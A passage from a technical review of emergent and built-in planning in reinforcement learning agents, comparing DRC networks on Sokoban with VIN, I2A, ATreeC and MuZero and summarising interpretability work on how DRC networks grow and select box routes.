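2. The first module updates its memory, which is also a grid. It uses i, its own previous state and the latest output of the top module. Each module above it does the same with the output of the module below.
3. The stack repeats step 2 until it has run N times on the same i. The modules have different weights from one another, but each keeps its own weights on every pass.
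4. The final layers combine the top module's output with i to produce a probability for each move and an estimate of the value.

If s is the memory of all D modules and f is one pass through the stack, the update for move t is:

sₜ = f( f( … f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) … , iₜ), iₜ ), with f applied N times

DRC(3,3) therefore makes nine module updates per move. The memory sₜ₋₁ carries over from the previous move, so computation can continue across moves. The design has no built-in component for simulating pushes or comparing possible futures, and training uses an ordinary model-free method.

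Guez and colleagues also added a marker for the board's edge and a shortcut that gives every cell a summary of the whole board. Without the shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same score. A simpler gated module with half the weights did almost as well as the ConvLSTM, while a module without gates made training unstable.

### The scores

The table shows the share of unfiltered test levels each network solved. The ResNet is a deep convolutional network with skip connections. The flat LSTM stacks and repeats its modules as DRC(3,3) does, but stores its memory as a plain list of numbers instead of a map.

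| Network | Built-in planning | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps | Published number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80% | 99% | 2,042,376 |
| ResNet | No | 14% | 96% | 52,584,982 |
| CNN | No | 25% | 92% | 2,089,222 |
| I2A, 15-step rollouts | Yes | 21% | 84% | 7,781,269 |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | No | 5% | 74% | 2,152,992 |
| ATreeC | Yes | 1% | 57% | 3,269,065 |
| VIN | Yes | 12% | 56% | 62,506 |

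The same study also tested navigation on 32×32 grids with random obstacles, the kind of task VIN was designed for:

| Network | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| VIN | 80% | 97% |
| CNN | 3% | 90% |

Here the built-in algorithm gave VIN a large early lead, and DRC overtook it only later, by two points. An inductive bias that fits the task can greatly reduce the experience a network needs, even if it does not raise the final score.

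DRC also learned quickly in Boxworld, a game in which the agent must open locked boxes in the right order and can use each key only once. After 200 million steps, it solved about 80% of levels, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet. But several methods eventually came close to 100%.

### New levels and limited data

Guez and colleagues tested generalisation and data efficiency, the first two of their behavioural signs of planning, by training DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and evaluating them on new ones. DRC(3,3) did better at every training set size. With 10,000 training levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1).

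DRC(3,3) generalised better than DRC(1,1), although a larger network might be expected to memorise more. It has about 300,000 more weights, but it also does about three times as much computation per move, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. DRC(3,3) also generalised better when both networks learned by imitating an expert.

When trained on only 1,000 levels, the networks solved fewer levels, even among those they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set helps an agent progress from easier levels to harder ones, whereas an agent with few levels may never solve the harder ones and so can't learn from them.

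They also took networks trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. The success rate fell by 3.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 for DRC(1,1). Weber and colleagues had found a drop of 34 points for I2A, from 87% to 53%. DRC(3,3) had evidently learned something that did not depend on the number of boxes.

The evidence on data efficiency is weaker because the experiments with fewer levels compared DRC networks only with each other. They don't show how VIN or I2A would have done with 1,000 levels. The designs can be compared on their scores after 20 million steps, which favour DRC on Sokoban, but the early scores in the navigation task favour VIN.

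### Thinking time

For the third test, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept updating its memory. They tested five DRC networks on 5,000 medium levels each. The pauses raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, but they did not help the flat LSTM.

Others have reproduced the effect. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and measured a gain of 4.7 points from six pauses, with a slight decline beyond 16 pauses. Their DRC(1,1) also improved. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found gains on medium and hard levels with up to five pauses.

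Two observations by Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the pauses help the agent plan, and don't only give its initially blank memory time to reach its usual working state. Levels that the agent needed more pauses to solve tended to have longer optimal solutions. And on levels that it solved with six pauses but not without them, the unpaused agent had put its first box on a target about four steps too early, a mistake that the added computation apparently prevented.

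The number of pauses a level needed had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm, so the pauses don't work like extra time in a conventional search. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced DRC's final layers so that it could play on larger boards, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved those up to 15×15 cells but failed on all larger ones, however long it paused. By contrast, extra sweeps kept helping QMDP-net on a much larger floor plan, though that task involved only navigation.

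### Stacking, repeating and explicit search

DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) all make nine module updates per move. DRC(9,1) runs nine different modules once each, and DRC(1,9) runs a single module nine times. On unfiltered levels, DRC(1,9) did worse than DRC(3,3), while DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but ended up with about the same performance as DRC(3,3). After a billion steps of training on medium levels, DRC(9,1) reached 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

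Repeating the same weights within a move therefore does not explain DRC's success. DRC(1,9) may have been limited by its small size, since it has no more weights than DRC(1,1). But DRC(9,1) does not repeat its weights within a move, and its only recurrence is the memory it carries from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues also tested DRC(9,1) on the hard levels, where it solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. Levin tree search, an ordinary search program guided by a DRC(1,1), solved 94% in ten hours. If each method attempted all 3,332 levels, the search took about 11 seconds per level and the network took less than one.

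Levin tree search keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. It always explores the one with the lowest d/π next, where d is the number of moves needed to get there and π is the probability the network gives to that sequence of moves. Orseau and colleagues proved that the search finds a solution after exploring at most d/π positions, using the solution's own d and π. For a 40-move solution, if the network gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, π is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, and the limit is about 2,700 positions. At 0.8 per move, the limit is about 300,000, so a modest improvement in the network can greatly reduce the search.

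In their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a small convolutional network that solved about 65% of levels alone. With Levin tree search, it solved all 1,000 unfiltered test levels. So did LAMA, a conventional planning program with no learning. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) presents a later version of the search that replaces the neural network with a simpler kind of model and compares well with the network-guided version on Boxoban.

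DRC's 99% solve rate was a record among learning agents of its time, but not among all Sokoban solvers. The comparison is uneven because the search programs had the exact rules and could find a complete solution before moving, whereas DRC had to learn the effects of its moves from experience and act at every step.

### Why the built-in planners did badly

Lack of tuning does not explain why the built-in planners lost. Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings for VIN on Sokoban and averaged the five best runs. For DRC, they averaged five runs with a single combination, though they had chosen that combination on Sokoban.

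VIN was poorly suited to Sokoban. Its value map has one number for each cell of a grid, which is enough for navigation, where only the agent's position changes. In Sokoban, the value of standing on a square also depends on where the boxes are, and an open 8×8 area allows about 38 million arrangements of one player and four boxes. VIN also had only about one thirty-third as many weights as DRC(3,3). Its 56% result is therefore weak evidence about whether a built-in planner suited to Sokoban would help.

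ATreeC's trees were only two or three moves deep, while the solutions that Levin tree search found averaged about 40 moves. Guez and colleagues also left out the extra loss on predicted rewards that had helped TreeQN on Atari, and they flattened the board into a list before it reached the tree, which discards the layout. The flat LSTM, which received its input in the same form, scored 25 points less than DRC(3,3).

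I2A had solved more than 90% of levels in its original experiments. Guez and colleagues give two reasons for the lower score. The original agent trained on a new level at every attempt, so it could not overfit to a fixed training set, and its model was trained beforehand instead of alongside the agent.

I2A's original score is about the same as the plain CNN's 92% in the new comparison, while the standard model-free network of 2017 stayed below 60%. Guez and colleagues used a deeper network and a different training algorithm, and either could explain the improvement. I2A's large lead in 2017 therefore depended partly on a weak baseline.

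DRC outperformed I2A and ATreeC even though both had more weights. The 52.6 million weights listed for the ResNet are probably a mistake. When Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt that network, it had 3.07 million weights. The original team told them privately that this was comparable to their own network and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. The ResNet that DRC beat was therefore probably not 25 times its size.

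The ResNet and the CNN beat every built-in planner, although neither has a memory or can use thinking time. A high score on unfiltered levels is therefore not evidence of planning as Guez and colleagues defined it. Their main evidence for planning is the pauses and the results with seven boxes.

DRC's ConvLSTM has local, map-shaped updates, which suit a game in which boxes and the player move one square at a time. The comparison with the flat LSTM shows how much these updates contribute to performance, so DRC's better results do not show that structure is unnecessary.

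The results show that a network with no built-in planning algorithm can learn to play Sokoban very well, handle more boxes than it trained with, and benefit from extra computation. They do not show that general networks plan better than networks with built-in planning, because one of the built-in planners in the comparison searched only two moves ahead and another could not represent the boxes.

### Later results on the same levels

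Thinker, a better-equipped planner, beat DRC early in training. Chung and colleagues compared it with the published DRC results and found that Thinker solved 88% of levels to DRC's 80% after 20 million steps, and 95% to 93% after 50 million. The other methods in their comparison, including MuZero, solved at most 45% after 50 million steps. They attributed DRC's strength to a prior well suited to the game. Thinker took about seven days to train on hardware that trained DRC in two. The comparison stopped at 50 million steps, so it doesn't show whether Thinker would have stayed ahead.

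With longer training, the unfiltered levels became too easy to separate good networks. The replication by Taufeeque and colleagues shows how the ResNet caught up on them but not on the medium levels:

| Training steps | Unfiltered: ResNet | DRC(3,3) | Medium: ResNet | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
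| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

Both networks trained only on unfiltered levels. The 17-point gap at the end may exaggerate DRC's advantage, because the medium set consists of levels that a network without memory between moves failed to solve, and the ResNet also lacks that memory.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues isolated the effect of that memory. They trained similar ConvLSTM networks in two versions, one that carried its state from move to move and one that reset it before each move. Every network made a single pass through its layers per move. Within each of three budgets for computation per move, they varied the number of layers and made shallower networks wider to compensate. The table shows the best result for each budget after 50 million steps, on 1,000 unfiltered test levels.

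| Computation per move | State carried over | State reset |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 92.7% (4 layers) | 74.6% (8 layers) |
| Medium | 96.7% (4 layers) | 86.7% (8 layers) |
| Large | 98.7% (4 layers) | 93.0% (16 layers) |

With a single layer and the large budget, the network that kept its state between moves solved 96.2% of levels, while the one that reset it solved 4.6%. Keeping state lets a network spread a long calculation over several moves, for instance while the player walks across an empty room. Otherwise the network has to fit the whole calculation into one pass, so it needs more layers.

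The ConvLSTM's memory cells may favour the version that uses them, so Anokhin and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler convolutional network that lacks them. This network also needed fewer layers when it carried its state from one move to the next. But the size of the effect probably depends on the set-up. The DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels also lost its state after every move, yet it solved about 95% of unfiltered levels.

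The best network in these experiments also beat Thinker's score on the same test set after the same number of steps in the real game. It did so without a model, a search tree or repeated passes within a move.

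## What the general network learned, set beside the built-in planners

Planning would explain a DRC's high scores and its gains from pausing, but so might a long chain of learned rules of thumb. To find out which one a DRC uses, researchers had to examine the numbers inside trained networks.

### Finding the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their DRC(3,3) at successive stages of training and found that most of the gain from pausing to think emerged within the first 70 million steps. After that, the gain grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network was learning for itself when to stop and think on medium levels.

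In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used *linear probes* to look for the agent's plan. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 memory values that one module keeps for that square.

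These probes did far better than probes that read the same facts from the picture of the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, trace routes from boxes to targets. Probes for the agent's action exactly two, three or ten moves ahead were only slightly better than the baseline. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of what will happen on each square rather than as a list of moves. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from pauses only once the probes could read this map well.

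A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether the agent used it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and gave the first square of the long route a pattern pointing along that route. Depending on the module they edited, the agent took the long walk in 90% to 99% of levels and the long push in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of similar size, it took the long walk in 28% to 34% and the long push in 4% to 32%.

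Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on the standard hard levels. Editing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction as intended in 49% of cases, while editing the agent's planned direction worked in only 7%. The plan seems to consist mainly of the boxes' routes, with the agent's own steps mostly following from them.

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It apparently learned to do this to gain time for planning. Using the probes, Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when a loop began and improved faster during loops than at other times. Forcing the agent to pause six times at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early loops.

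### How the routes grow

When Bush and colleagues drew the arrows after each pass through the network, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time, until they met. If two routes led to the same target, one usually moved to another target. These observations come from selected examples on hand-made levels, but another experiment measured the growth more systematically.

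In that experiment, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the first box onto its target, but this seals the corridor. If the network builds its plan backward from the far end, it should need more time to avoid this mistake in a longer corridor. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed zero, one, two and three pauses, respectively, to solve at least half of the levels. Each pause allows three passes, so the plan grew by very roughly one square per pass, about as fast as values spread in a VIN with narrow kernels.

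In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced this growth to individual weights. The three modules of a DRC(3,3) produce 96 maps of numbers, or channels. In 59 of these, which the researchers call *path channels*, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 11%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41%.

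The weights between these channels build a route as follows:

1. **Start.** Weights that read the board activate a few squares next to each box and target.
2. **Extend.** Kernels copy this activation to the next square in the same direction. Weaker kernels carry it around corners, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. **Stop.** Walls, boxes and targets add negative numbers, which keep the route from running past them.
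4. **Prune.** If a route hits a wall, the negative number spreads back along it through the same kernels. This erases the last few squares and lets another branch grow.
5. **Choose.** Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the last two steps by interfering with them. When they forced the negative numbers at a wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall. In another level, a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Normally one route faded within a couple of moves, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the weights that let the two directions suppress each other.

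Their account also suggested a fix for one of the DRC's failures. The network could not solve zigzag corridors larger than 15×15 cells, however long it paused. Making the extension weights 1.2 times as strong let it solve them up to 25×25, so long routes had apparently been fading before they were complete. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but its main features also appeared in four others that started from different random weights.

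Routes can also develop without repeated passes. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same kind of plan in a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for box movements improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements improved until about the sixteenth. Anokhin and colleagues probed two of their recurrent networks, which make one pass per move. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well.

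### The parts side by side

The table compares the DRC with three built-in planners. MuZero, which runs MCTS on a model it has learned, stands for programmed search.

| System | Model of the world | Candidate plans | How they grow | How the system evaluates them | How a bad plan loses | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | Kernels shared by all cells, plus a reward map | Implicit in a map of values | From the goal, one cell per sweep | Value of each action | A higher value replaces it | Peak in the reward map |
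| TreeQN | A learned layer for each action | Branches of a small tree | Every action, to a fixed depth | Predicted rewards and values | A soft maximum gives it little weight | Weights that predict rewards and values |
| MuZero | A separate learned network | Paths in a growing tree | One new state at a time | Average predicted return | The search visits it less | Weights that predict rewards and values |
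| DRC | Partial, spread across many kernels | Route segments on shared maps | From boxes and targets at once | Strength of activation | Negative numbers erase it, or a rival suppresses it | Target channels, and weights that start routes at targets |

The DRC's procedure most resembles two textbook methods. It grows a plan from both ends, as in *bidirectional search*, and spreads it step by step across a map, much as in value iteration. Bidirectional search can be very efficient when the end point is known, because each half covers only part of the distance. None of the three built-in planners in the table works from both ends. Bush and colleagues argue that Sokoban suits working from both ends unusually well, since boxes and targets are obvious places to start, and that the benefit came from letting the network find a procedure to fit the game.

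The resemblance to tree search is weaker. Each node in MuZero's tree represents the whole situation after a particular sequence of moves. Nobody has found representations of whole future situations in a DRC. The DRC represents all its routes on the same maps, so it can extend many at once, but this makes the order of the pushes harder to represent. It keeps track of some of that order with separate short-term and long-term channels. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

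The DRC also has no separate simulator that a researcher could run, whereas in TreeQN or MuZero, one can feed an action to the learned model and get a predicted next state. The DRC's extension kernels encode only where a box or the agent ends up after a move and which moves a wall prevents, knowledge that Taufeeque and colleagues describe as part of a transition model.

The DRC also differs from a VIN in keeping its planned routes in memory from one move to the next. A VIN recomputes its values for every move, so its plan would reflect a new shortcut at once. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the DRC's planned route during play, the network found a way around it in their examples. But when they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the old one. They suspect that it treats some routes as finished and stops searching for alternatives.

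### Whether this counts as search

Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their view. In 2024 they defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded with low confidence that the DRC did not do this, because they had not found it holding two plans at once or comparing their values. In 2025 they found rival routes in the network and the weights through which these routes compete. They now call the network a mesa-optimiser and describe the path channels as something like a learned value function.

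The evidence for the first half of this claim is good. The network generates alternative routes, drops those that run into walls and selects one of the rest. This counts as emergent search because neither the network's architecture nor its training targets specified such a procedure.

The second half is less secure. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser also requires the system to represent an objective internally and use it to score the options. MuZero and TreeQN score options with predicted rewards and values, which a researcher can read off at every imagined state. The DRC's activations determine which route is chosen, but they don't measure reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step in training, so a longer route should score lower, yet the activations don't reflect a route's length. Shorter routes tend to be chosen simply because they connect first. Breadth-first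 search, which explores outwards from the start one step at a time, also finds the shortest route first without comparing lengths.

Whether the DRC is a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicit an objective has to be. The network clearly represents where the targets are, but the preference for putting boxes on them seems to exist only in the weights that start and extend the routes. No one has isolated a single quantity that the network maximises. In a VIN, by contrast, a researcher can move the goal by editing one peak in the reward map.

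### Testing the methods on known planners

Bush and colleagues used random patterns in their interventions as a negative control, to check that the method does not appear to work when it shouldn't. A positive control would apply the same methods to a network already known to plan, to see whether they find the plan and describe it correctly. Built-in planners seem well suited to this because their code specifies the right answer. However, neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues report such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one.

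In XLVIN, Deac and colleagues could read much of the information about state values from the encoder before any planning steps had run. Researchers who rely on a successful probe can therefore misidentify where in a network planning happens.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared built-in planners with a DRC. The study trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the predictor received only the current board and move, and 87% when it also received the most-visited line of play from MuZero's search. Giving the predictor the DRC's memory improved accuracy only moderately. The activations of IMPALA, a model-free agent that the study classed as non-planning, also gave a moderate improvement, so the DRC's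 improvement was not evidence of a plan.

This experiment tested how useful each agent's internal information is, not whether a method can discover planning. The predictor received MuZero's plan in readable form, as a sequence of predicted boards and actions, while the DRC's plan was hidden among its activations. To make the comparison fair, the researchers would have had to hide MuZero's plan too.

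A proper positive control could start with a VIN trained on mazes. One team would record the value map after every sweep. A second team would receive the unlabeled weights and activations and use the probes, interventions and weight analysis developed for the DRC to work out what the network does. They should find that values spread from the goal, that the network takes a maximum over actions, and that editing the values redirects the agent. Their findings would have to be checked against the network's own computation, because its latent MDP need not match the real maze.

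The same team should also examine networks that have the parts of a planner but can't look ahead. In I2A's copy-model agent and MCTSnet with its sham simulator, those parts receive no useful predictions. If a method found equally good evidence of lookahead in these networks and in the working versions, it would be detecting something other than planning.

Testing on MuZero would check for the opposite error, because probes of the network alone could miss a plan whose search tree is stored outside it, in ordinary program memory. TreeQN is a less reliable test case because its branches may not represent real futures. Success with a VIN would not guarantee success with a DRC, which spreads its routes over dozens of overlapping channels instead of keeping one value per cell.

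In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a DRC trained on Sokoban and asked whether it formed internal plans. They cut off web access and withheld the results of Bush and colleagues' study, which they had divided into 11 findings. The agents recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 findings per run. They did best at finding representations of future moves, had more trouble with interventions, and missed that plans grow from both ends. Du and Chung could score the agents only against what human researchers had already found, whereas a built-in planner's code would also reveal anything those researchers had missed.

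## MuZero: programmed tree search over a learned model

MuZero's search is ordinary code, so nobody has to probe the network to find out whether it searches. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero ran Monte Carlo tree search on the true rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept the search but replaced the rules with a network that learns to predict what follows from a move. The Predictron and value prediction networks had already introduced models of this kind, and MuZero added a much larger search and a learned policy to guide it.

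### Three learned functions

The network has three parts, which train together:

- **Representation (h)** turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state. This state is the root of the search tree.
- **Dynamics (g)** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction (f)** takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a probability for each action. The search uses these probabilities as its *prior*, a first guess at which actions deserve attention.

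In symbols, where o stands for an observation, s for a hidden state, p for the prior and v for the value:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function runs once per search. After that, each new node in the tree takes one call to the dynamics function and one to the prediction function, and the search never uses the real game. The table shows what this replaced.

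| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | Rules | Dynamics function |
| Which moves are legal | Rules, at every node | Rules at the root, learned prior below it |
| Whether the game is over | Rules | No check; the search continues past the end |
| Who is winning and which moves look good | Network | Network |

People programmed the order of the search steps, the formula for selecting actions, the averaging of returns and the rule for choosing a move from the finished tree. Apart from the legal moves at the root, all the information these steps use comes from training.

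### One choice inside the tree

At each node, the search follows the action with the highest score:

Q̄(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the prior, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions at that node. The factor c is 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only to 1.29 after 800 tries. Q̄ is the action's average return on a scale from 0 to 1. Atari scores have no fixed limits, so the search sets the scale using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far.

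Suppose the search has passed through a node 16 times, going left 15 times and right once. The prior is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Left has averaged 40 points and right 30. Values in the tree range from 10 to 60, so the rescaled averages are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Action | Rescaled average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 1.25 × 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0.4 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

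The search goes right. If this simulation returns 50 points, the average for right rises to 40 and its score becomes 0.94, compared with 0.86 for left, so the search goes right again. If it returns only 30 points, the score for right drops to 0.74 and the search goes back to left.

A low prior can keep an action almost unexplored. With equal priors of 0.5, right would have scored 1.65 and left 0.76, and the search would have tried right more often long before this point.

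MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks its actual move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each action at the root. If 30 of 50 simulations went left and 20 went right, the agent goes left with probability 60%. In the last quarter of Atari training, it raises the counts to the fourth power before sampling, which increases that probability to 84%.

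### Training on what happened next

To train the network, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that the agent really took. It compares the predictions at each step with the record:

lₜ = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ], for k from 0 to 5

The three terms measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and another small term discourages large weights. The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The policy target π is the share of simulations that took each action at the root, so training gradually moves the network's prior towards these shares.

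At k = 3, for example, the network has predicted three moves ahead without receiving the positions those moves led to. Its value is trained to match what followed from the third position, and its policy is trained to match how the search distributed its simulations when the agent reached that position. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the third position, so the hidden state can contain anything that produces the right predictions.

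### The results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. A variant that reran its search on old games reached 731% from 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent given the same amount of data.

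Searching longer helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet it kept up with AlphaZero, which has a perfect model, when both had up to ten seconds. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gain stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

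### When a wrong model is good enough

A model can be a poor simulator and still be good to plan with. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is so. Their definition uses the Bellman update, the basic step of value iteration with the actions left to a fixed policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

The update takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns the expected reward plus the discounted value of v at the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

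Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, one worth 0 and the other worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, gives the same update because the average value is the same, even though the action never leads to that state. But under a different goal, the three states would have different values, and the third might no longer be worth the average of the other two.

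Adding policies or functions to the sets therefore rules out models until only the true one is left. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. If the model has to be right for every policy, each independent function lowers the upper bound on how many numbers remain free by 400, and 100 functions reduce it to zero. Planning for one task requires far fewer functions, so a small network can use its capacity for those. In experiments by Grimm and colleagues on small tasks, models trained this way led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models had little capacity.

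A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), required only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. Many models that misrepresent the environment meet this standard even when it covers all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in reality. Checking only the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is enough. But leaving out even one of these can break the guarantee, because if it is the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it and lead the planner to choose a worse one.

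Grimm and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard. But MuZero trains only on games it played itself, which cover a small share of all possible policies. The theory does not guarantee that the model is accurate for the other policies, and a planner would have to search among those to find a better policy than its current one.

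### Plans the agent would not normally try

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how serious this gap is. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned in the real game.

Predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost exact over short stretches, but errors grew with the length of the sequence, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) covered in training. He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. Predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the policies that the same agents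 followed later. This was less evident in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the rewards of different policies to diverge.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the value network and had the search score new nodes by random play inside the model. They ran this search once with the agent's prior and once with equal priors for all actions.

| Game | Equal priors | The agent's prior |
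|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | Beat the raw policy network, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the raw policy network, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Did not beat the raw policy network |

Even where search with the agent's prior helped, it helped much less than the same search on the true model. Besides saving time, a low prior keeps the search away from unfamiliar actions, which the model gets wrong. In Cart Pole, the search explored paths with smaller prediction errors under the agent's prior than under equal priors. But a low prior also keeps the search away from good plans that are unfamiliar.

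Random play is a severe test of such a model because it consists largely of moves the agent would not make. In Lunar Lander, the search could also run 128 steps ahead, although the model had trained on ten. These failures show that the model is not a general simulator of the game. They do not show that MuZero's search is useless, because the complete MuZero uses its value network instead of random play. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to represent values and policies. If so, part of MuZero's strength comes from extra computation that training can shape freely, as it does in networks without a programmed search.

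### Hidden states turned back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what the imagined states contain. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and gave each one a decoder that redraws the screen or board from the hidden state.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few predicted moves and blurry after 20. The decoded Atari images were worse, particularly for small moving objects, and in Breakout the ball could be missing before the model had predicted any steps. Guei and colleagues also ran the model from the first move of a game to the last. The predicted sequence stayed close to the real one throughout the board games but drifted away in the Atari games, where only predictions five steps ahead, the distance used in training, stayed close.

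These pictures probably overstate how well the original MuZero's hidden states represent real observations. Training the decoder also trained the hidden states to keep visual detail, and the Atari versions had another loss that pulled imagined states towards the encodings of real ones. The original MuZero has neither of these training signals.

The search trees for Gomoku contained impossible positions, with stones placed on occupied points or moves played after a player had won. The decoder produced blurry images of these positions. The impossible positions did little harm because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

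Larger searches made the Go and Gomoku players stronger and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's general resilience to the averaging in its search. In Go, some imagined values were too high and others too low, so averages over many steps were much more accurate than single predictions. But averaging cannot remove errors that are consistently too high or consistently too low, and in Pong it did not change the size of the error. Their conclusion that planning corrects the model's mistakes is therefore best supported for Go.

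MuZero is programmed to search before every move, but it searches using a learned model that may not be accurate. A printout of the search tree does not show whether a node corresponds to a position that could occur.

### New levels and new tasks

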